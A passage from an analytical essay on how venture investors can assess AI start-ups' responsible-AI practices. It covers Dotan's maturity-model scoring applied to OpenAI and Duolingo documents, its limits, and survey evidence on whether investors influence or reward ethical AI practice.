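Company A has excellent policies but does little to find or reduce risks. Dotan and colleagues regard this pattern as a possible sign of ethics washing, or appearing responsible through statements or policies that change little in practice. Company A could also be a large company that has just started and begun with its policies, and an investor can find out by scoring it again a year later. Company B acts on risks without having studied them, so it may be working on the wrong ones. Company C does reasonable work but hasn't organized it, which is common in small companies and probably the easiest of these problems for an investor to help with.

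After scoring the individual statements, the evaluator can also average the scores by subject, such as fairness or security. These averages show which companies concentrate on familiar risks. Partnership on AI (2025) found this imbalance in a sample of company disclosures, of which 80% covered cybersecurity breaches and related failures, 64% covered bias and fairness, and 30% covered the environmental harm of AI. Only 10% described concerns or views that stakeholders had raised, so many companies might also score badly on input diversity.

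Averages can be misleading because they weight every statement equally. For software that sorts job applications, bias matters much more than electricity use, and a good environmental score shouldn't make up for a bad one on fairness. The investor should decide which risks matter most for the product before looking at the averages.

### OpenAI and Duolingo in 2023

Dotan and her co-authors demonstrate the scoring on two documents from 2023. One is OpenAI's "Our approach to AI safety", a public statement of about 1,200 words published that April. The other is Duolingo's 18-page set of responsible AI standards for the English test it offers university applicants. The demonstration covers only the topic of measuring risk and uses no other evidence.

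OpenAI's coverage is low. Its statement covers only two areas on NIST's list, performance and privacy, and the authors find the omission of fairness and intellectual property especially striking. It also discusses protecting children, which isn't on the list. Duolingo's coverage is high and lacks only environmental impact and third-party issues such as copyright.

OpenAI's robustness is also low, because the statement gives little detail. It reports that GPT-4 was "40% more likely to produce factual content than GPT-3.5" but not how OpenAI measured this or how often either model was wrong. The claim would fit a rise from 50% to 70% or from 20% to 28%. Duolingo's robustness is medium. Its standards set out goals and the activities needed to reach them, but provide little evidence that staff carry out those activities.

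Both companies get a low rating for input diversity. OpenAI mentions learning from users without explaining whose feedback it collects or how it uses that feedback. Duolingo requires staff to document how its AI affects people, but not to talk to test takers or universities.

OpenAI therefore has 3 points and a score of 1, and Duolingo has 6 points and a score of 3. The end of the appendix describes a four-point scale of agreement, while the rest of the paper uses a five-point scale. The five-point rule also gives the final ratings of 1 and 3.

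The authors then compare OpenAI's statement with its Preparedness Framework, a 27-page document from December 2023. The framework deals with catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. It describes in detail how OpenAI planned to track these risks and who would be responsible. The authors find no comparable detail in the safety statement about risks such as fairness. OpenAI could evidently write a thorough plan for risks it took seriously, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain why its safety statement was so brief.

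The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because a short overview for the public will nearly always have less detail than a long set of standards for one product. The 1 is a rating of what outsiders could learn from a single document in 2023, and it would be a mistake to use it as a rating of OpenAI today. It also shows a problem with the scoring, because a company can get the same number whether evaluators found evidence that it doesn't do something or merely found no evidence that it does. Evaluators are asked to note which of these they found, so an investor has to read the notes.

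### How far to trust a score

Different people will give the same company different scores, and Dotan and colleagues expect "vast variations." Suppose one evaluator rates a company medium on everything, for 6 points and a score of 3. A stricter colleague who lowers one rating to low gets 5 points and a score of 2, while a more generous one who raises two ratings to high gets 8 points and a score of 4. Dotan and colleagues tried the model out with start-up leaders, investors and AI ethics experts, but they don't report how closely the participants' scores agreed.

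They reply that judging responsibility is inherently subjective and that this is "a feature, not a bug". The aim is to make evaluators explain their judgments and cite evidence that others can check. They also planned to study how groups use the model, so that later evaluators would know what typically earns each score. This is a good answer for a company that wants to improve, because the discussion helps it. It is much less useful to an investor choosing between two companies that different people scored. That investor should have the same two people score both companies independently, then compare their reasons.

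The model also rates what a company does about risks, not how well those efforts work. A company could test carefully for bias every month and still sell a biased product. The statement on reducing bias only requires the system to meet the company's own standards, which may be low. NIST takes the same approach. Dotan and her coauthors chose it deliberately, arguing that what counts as fair depends so much on context that organizations need room to define and measure it for themselves.

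They have a point, because no single test of fairness would suit both an English exam and an image generator. But an investor looks at one product at a time and can choose a test that suits it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University, list a focus on both process and outcomes as their first requirement. A check on outcomes would be fairly easy to add to the maturity model, because a company that deserves a good score for measuring risk will have documented its test results, which the investor can ask to see.

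A company may also learn to produce good scores without becoming more responsible. Dotan and her coauthors acknowledge this, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. They reply that direct measures of harm have the same weakness, and that companies have less reason to cheat when the framework is voluntary. They also warn against using the model as a checklist.

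Their second reply doesn't work for venture capital. NIST's framework may be voluntary, but if a fund won't invest in companies that score below 3, founders who need the money have a strong reason to exaggerate. Written evidence is also easier to fake than it was in 2023, since a language model can now draft 18 pages of plausible standards in minutes. An investor should give more weight to records that come from doing the work, such as an incident log with two years of entries or a dated test that delayed a release. Faking these takes more effort, and the engineers may contradict them.

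A score is most useful for helping an investor decide what to ask. Duolingo's score of 3 means little by itself, but an investor who looks at the ratings behind it can ask whether staff follow the standards and when anyone last consulted a test taker. The investor can have the same evaluators ask the same questions a year later to see whether the answers have changed.

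## Whether investors do this, and whether it changes companies

Dotan's approach depends on the claims that investors can change how AI companies behave and that responsible practice pays. Academics have surveyed AI start-ups about their ethics, and groups that promote responsible investment have surveyed investors. So far, the results support both claims only weakly.

### Who influences start-ups

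Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI Development*, analyzed an early 2021 survey of AI start-ups. They contacted 3,790 companies worldwide and received 225 responses, a rate of 6%. The companies that answered were about four years old and had 36 employees on average.

Of these companies, 58% had ethical AI principles. Because of their principles, 37 had turned down business, 33 had dropped training data and 10 had dismissed an employee. More than half of the companies with principles had done at least one of these things, so the principles did affect some companies' decisions. The others may have ignored theirs, or may never have faced a case that tested them.

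Start-ups that shared data with a large technology firm were about 23 percentage points more likely to have principles. The difference was similar for start-ups with experience of complying with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Start-ups with a data-sharing partner were also more likely to have given something up for their principles, for example by refusing a customer. The authors don't claim that the partners caused this, since technology firms may prefer to work with start-ups that already have principles.

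The results for investors are confusing. According to the paper's abstract, start-ups with earlier funding from institutional investors, beyond the seed round, were more likely to have principles. But in the analysis of this funding alone, those start-ups were about 25 points less likely to have them. The abstract's claim seems to come from a further analysis that also considered whether a company had raised money by the end of 2019. Companies with both kinds of funding were more likely to have principles than the two separate effects would predict, but based on the coefficients, they were still about 16 points less likely to have them than companies with neither.

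*Ethics and AI Startups*, an earlier summary of the survey by Bessen, Impink and colleagues, reported that prior funding didn't appear to be related to whether a start-up had principles. The abstract of the published conference version, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), doesn't mention funding. The survey doesn't support the claim that investors make start-ups adopt principles.

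The survey doesn't refute Dotan either. Few venture investors were asking about AI ethics in 2021, so it shows the effect of ordinary funding rather than of the due diligence she recommends. The result for technology firms even fits her general idea that a company listens to those it depends on.

*Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of AI start-ups, reports a more direct influence, in which people with power over a start-up's finances affected how its founders talked about the benefits of their technology. Outsiders also tended to treat accuracy figures, without any context, as a sign of good AI. If investors ask only about accuracy, founders will presumably emphasize it.

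The same study found that some founders avoided venture capital, so Dotan's method does not apply to them. It also suggests that founders with ethical aims could look for investors who share those aims. If they do, a fund with a responsible portfolio may have attracted companies that were already responsible, without changing any of them.

### Whether responsible practice pays

The best evidence on funding comes from a larger survey by the same group of researchers, reported in *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024). It received 376 responses from 4,593 start-ups (8%). Having an ethics policy was not associated with raising more money, but actions such as dropping data, turning down business and hiring minority programmers were associated with further venture funding.

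According to a summary of the research by Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, taking one such action had little relationship with a start-up's funding, but taking three or more had a significant one. The relationship also appeared stronger for companies with more complex systems, such as neural networks. The researchers' explanation is that a founder can easily copy a policy from another company's website, while investors can learn something about a company from actions that take more resources.

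That is plausible, but the cause could easily run the other way. A start-up with good prospects of raising money is better able to discard data and pay for expert advice. A growing company hires more programmers, so it is more likely to have hired a woman or someone from a minority, which the researchers count as an ethical action. Good managers may also be better at both ethics and fundraising. Controlling for size or location doesn't remove this problem, because neither captures how promising a company looked to investors.

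A venture fund profits when it sells its stake for more than it paid, and a company can raise several rounds and still fail. The surveys therefore offer some encouragement to founders, who want funding, but don't show that Dotan's due diligence improves an investor's returns. A fund could test this by offering help with responsible AI to a random half of its new companies and comparing the two halves several years later. Few funds invest in enough companies to get a clear answer alone, so several would have to cooperate.

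### What venture firms do

ILPA cites a 2021 review of 122 venture capital firms, of which only 16% to 24% considered ESG when investing.

For Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023), Amnesty and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre examined the ten largest venture firms that had invested in generative AI, along with two accelerators, which run short programs for very young companies. They searched each firm's website for a commitment to responsible technology, a policy, relevant due diligence and support for portfolio companies, and gave each a score of up to 16 points.

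Nine of the twelve investors scored zero, including Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and the accelerator Y Combinator, which had 37 generative AI investments. General Catalyst scored 6 and Insight Partners 8, and both were developing checks for risks such as discrimination. Techstars, the other accelerator, scored 12 and was the only investor that said it did human rights due diligence, so none of the ten venture firms said they did.

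A firm's website is weak evidence of what it does during a deal, and a firm could test a product for bias without calling it human rights work. The researchers wrote to all twelve firms to ask about their practices, then wrote again with their findings, but none replied. Andreessen Horowitz, at least, probably deserved its zero, since its co-founder Marc Andreessen had recently named "tech ethics" and "risk management" as part of a "demoralization campaign" against technology.

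Other firms, including General Catalyst and Insight Partners, were more willing to make promises. In November 2023 they signed commitments from the group Responsible Innovation Labs and agreed to make "reasonable efforts" to consult them during due diligence. Over 100 venture funds and others in the technology industry have signed, according to *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development in Absence of Regulatory Guidance*, a briefing by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Signing takes a fund about as little effort as publishing a policy takes a start-up. Radical Ventures did something more useful when it released its own due diligence framework and asked other investors to share redacted cases. A collection of these cases would show what investors asked and whether the answers changed any decisions.

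More recent surveys have asked investors directly. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) reports on a survey of American and European LPs by VentureESG and the Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for people to have more control over their data. The organizers spoke with more than 50 institutions, but Fehlinger doesn't say how many answered the survey. Of those that did, 88% were interested in evidence-based questions about data and AI to put to venture funds. One European LP said that "we simply don't really understand yet what good looks like".

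Reframe Venture, an investor network, surveyed venture investors from September 2025 to February 2026 with Project Liberty Institute and ImpactVC, a network of impact investors. They sent the survey to their own communities. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) puts one network at over 500 venture investors and the other at 700 members. In Reframe Venture's newsletter *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025), the organizers said they had 50 responses and wanted 100. They ended up with 56 responses and 30 interviews, according to Fehlinger's *Pioneering VC Survey* (2026).

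The table compares the two surveys. Some of its figures come from *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, an ImpactAlpha article by Oliver Nixon, who led the research on venture investors.

| | LPs (published February 2025) | Venture investors (published March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Number who answered | Not given | 56 |
| Main belief | 75% see the harms of data and AI as a long-term investment risk | 73% think companies with stronger responsible AI practices are more likely to succeed financially |
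| Enough expertise on responsible AI | 19% | 27% |
| Enough expertise or confidence on ESG generally | 75% | 74% |

People who answer an open call about responsible AI probably care about it already. The organizers also offer training and tools on the subject, so they have an interest in finding demand. The 73% figure reflects a belief about which companies will succeed, which isn't evidence that they do. A larger share, 91%, saw opportunities in products that make AI more trustworthy, but an investor can buy a stake in a company that sells AI testing software without testing the rest of the portfolio.

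The figures on practice are more convincing because they are unflattering. Only 14% of the venture investors, or about eight people, rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as "good". UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026) adds that fewer than half included responsible AI in their due diligence. The respondents were volunteers from networks for responsible and impact investors, so the share across the whole industry is probably lower.

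### A toolkit for the investors who want one

The organizers of the second survey also released a Responsible AI Due Diligence Tool in late 2025, with support from the software company Zendesk. Fehlinger's 2026 article calls it the first practical framework designed specifically for venture capital investment, although Dotan had published hers two and a half years earlier.

Dotan's procedure and Reframe Venture's toolkit both take account of a company's stage and expect the investor to use judgment. Reframe Venture tells investors not to send its tool to founders as a form. Dotan's procedure begins with the product's legal class and the people it might harm, while the toolkit, as Project Liberty Institute describes it, gives more attention to weaknesses in the company. These include blind spots, postponed technical or governance work, and dependence on one supplier's model.

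An investor using the toolkit might ask what would happen if the supplier of a start-up's AI model doubled its prices or withdrew the model. Dotan's four principles don't cover this question, which matters to the many start-ups that build on someone else's model. The toolkit's questions about "agency" also go beyond her questions about human control by covering whether the company controls its own data and models. An investor could sensibly use both the toolkit and Dotan's principles, because a start-up with excellent control over its technology can still use it to harm people.

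The two projects are connected through VentureESG, which supported Dotan's research and whose co-founder Johannes Lenhard also co-founded Reframe Venture. But the toolkit's makers credit a working group, interviews and meetings with investors and academics, and their announcements don't mention Dotan, so they may have reached similar questions independently. Nixon reports fast-growing interest in the toolkit, though he doesn't say how many deals it has affected.

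### Why a fund may skip the checks

A fund can have good questions and still decide not to ask them. In *Due Diligence Dilemma*, Aran and Packin study how investors missed warning signs at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that raised over $2 billion before it collapsed. They write about fraud, but the problem is probably worse for AI ethics, because fraud usually costs investors money, which gives them more reason to look for it.

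They argue that because about 6% of investments typically produce 60% or more of venture returns, funds are desperate not to miss one of them. A firm that is slow to do due diligence can lose the deal and its reputation with founders, so it is tempted to rely on the due diligence of other investors, who may well be doing the same.

In an older survey of nearly 900 venture investors, firms spent an average of 118 hours on each investment and called ten references. Aran and Packin think these figures are out of date because investors in the recent boom often made few calls or none. Firms usually have more time for checks in a downturn. AI start-ups, the companies Dotan most wants investors to examine, have been at the center of a boom, so investors have the least time to check them.

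Suppose a fund puts equal amounts into 20 companies. If one collapses after an AI scandal, the fund loses at most 5% of its money. If the fund doesn't invest in a company that would have returned 30 times the investment, it gives up one and a half times the whole fund.

A risk can destroy a company and barely affect the fund that owns part of it, which is a serious problem for the argument that AI ethics is a material risk to GPs. LPs, who often invest in several funds, may also do better if GPs skip the checks. Employees and customers can't spread their losses across several investments, and many assume that a famous investor has examined the company. If a harmful product succeeds, the fund even profits from it, the case that troubled Dotan and Pandian in their discussion of fiduciary duty.

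Some of Dotan's proposals help with time pressure. A fund that sets its limits in advance avoids debating them in the middle of a deal, and her contract and board tools let it do much of the work after it has invested. For example, a founder can quickly promise to test a product for bias within six months, and the deal doesn't have to wait for the result. Such promises are probably her best answer to the dilemma, although a founder with several offers can still choose an investor who doesn't ask for one.

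Dotan's scorecard could also make it less risky for investors to rely on one another. If the lead investor recorded what it had checked and showed the others its evidence, they would not have to trust its reputation alone. She designed the procedure for one investor at a time, so funds would have to arrange the sharing themselves and get the founder's consent.

Following the advice to tell LPs how much weight a fund gives AI ethics could have legal consequences. Aran and Packin explain that partnership agreements often limit a GP's legal duties and that GPs rarely promise specific checks. But a GP that promises due diligence and doesn't do it may be liable for misrepresentation, so an LP with a written promise of AI due diligence on every deal would have something to enforce.

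LPs would have to ask for it first. Pandian and Dunbar heard that some LPs are afraid to press GPs because they could lose access to the GPs' funds. This may be changing. Reframe Venture argues that LPs can demand more while venture firms are finding it harder to raise money, and about half of the investors in its survey expected responsible AI to come up in their next fundraising.

None of this makes a fund pay for harm to outsiders. Aran and Packin suggest official but non-binding guidance, a voluntary industry code, and prosecutions for fraud and gross negligence. A code would make it easier to ask awkward questions, because founders would hear them from every investor who had signed, and it could use Dotan's questions for the part on AI. But the firms with the most popular deals would have the least reason to sign. Amnesty International wants governments to make human rights due diligence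 compulsory, which would bind those firms too. Aran and Packin worry that strict rules would lead founders to raise money elsewhere without making deals any sounder.

### How Dotan's views have developed

Dotan has changed how she presents responsible AI to investors. In 2022 she was adding AI questions to ESG questionnaires, but after the backlash against ESG she put more weight on whether AI works. In early 2025 she told ImpactAlpha that President Trump might have "a different version of AI ethics", but she didn't think his new administration had abandoned the subject.

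Dotan's advice to talk about whether AI works looks well judged, since Nixon finds that American LPs are asking venture firms about AI risk directly, without bringing in ESG, though he doesn't connect this with Dotan. The advice changes her presentation more than her method, because her 2023 article already appealed to financial performance.

Dotan's research on mismatches between companies' policies and practice, which she calls "decoupling", offers more guidance on what investors should look for. She told Pondering AI that good work without a policy is fragile because nothing ensures that it continues. In large companies, product teams often saw the ethics staff as people whose job was to stop them.

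Investors could easily create the same problem from outside. The quickest way for a founder to satisfy a fund with a long questionnaire is to write a policy. The start-up surveys suggest that investors don't reward policies alone, but a founder may not know that. Dotan's 2023 procedure already included questions about daily work as well as documents, so the research doesn't contradict it, but it gives investors a reason to spend more time on the workflow questions and to help companies write down good habits they already have.

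In the same interview, she said she thinks it is a mistake to present responsible AI to users as something entirely new, because most people already know not to leave a hose running or cheat in an exam. She would like them to apply the same thinking to AI's use of resources and to passing off generated work as their own. She also wants them to consider which uses are worth pursuing and how their tasks should change now that they have AI. She doesn't excuse the companies that build the models, which in her view "pretend it's only up to the users".

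Teaching people to use AI thoughtfully adds to her case for investors without replacing it. It requires no power over a company, so it can reach founders who avoid venture capital and firms whose investors never ask about responsible AI. It would also help the funds, since a deal team that knows from experience where a chatbot goes wrong will ask better questions about one. But many of the people AI affects aren't the ones using it. A job applicant can't choose the software that sorts the applications, however thoughtful the applicant is, so someone with influence over the software's maker still has to ask whether it is fair.
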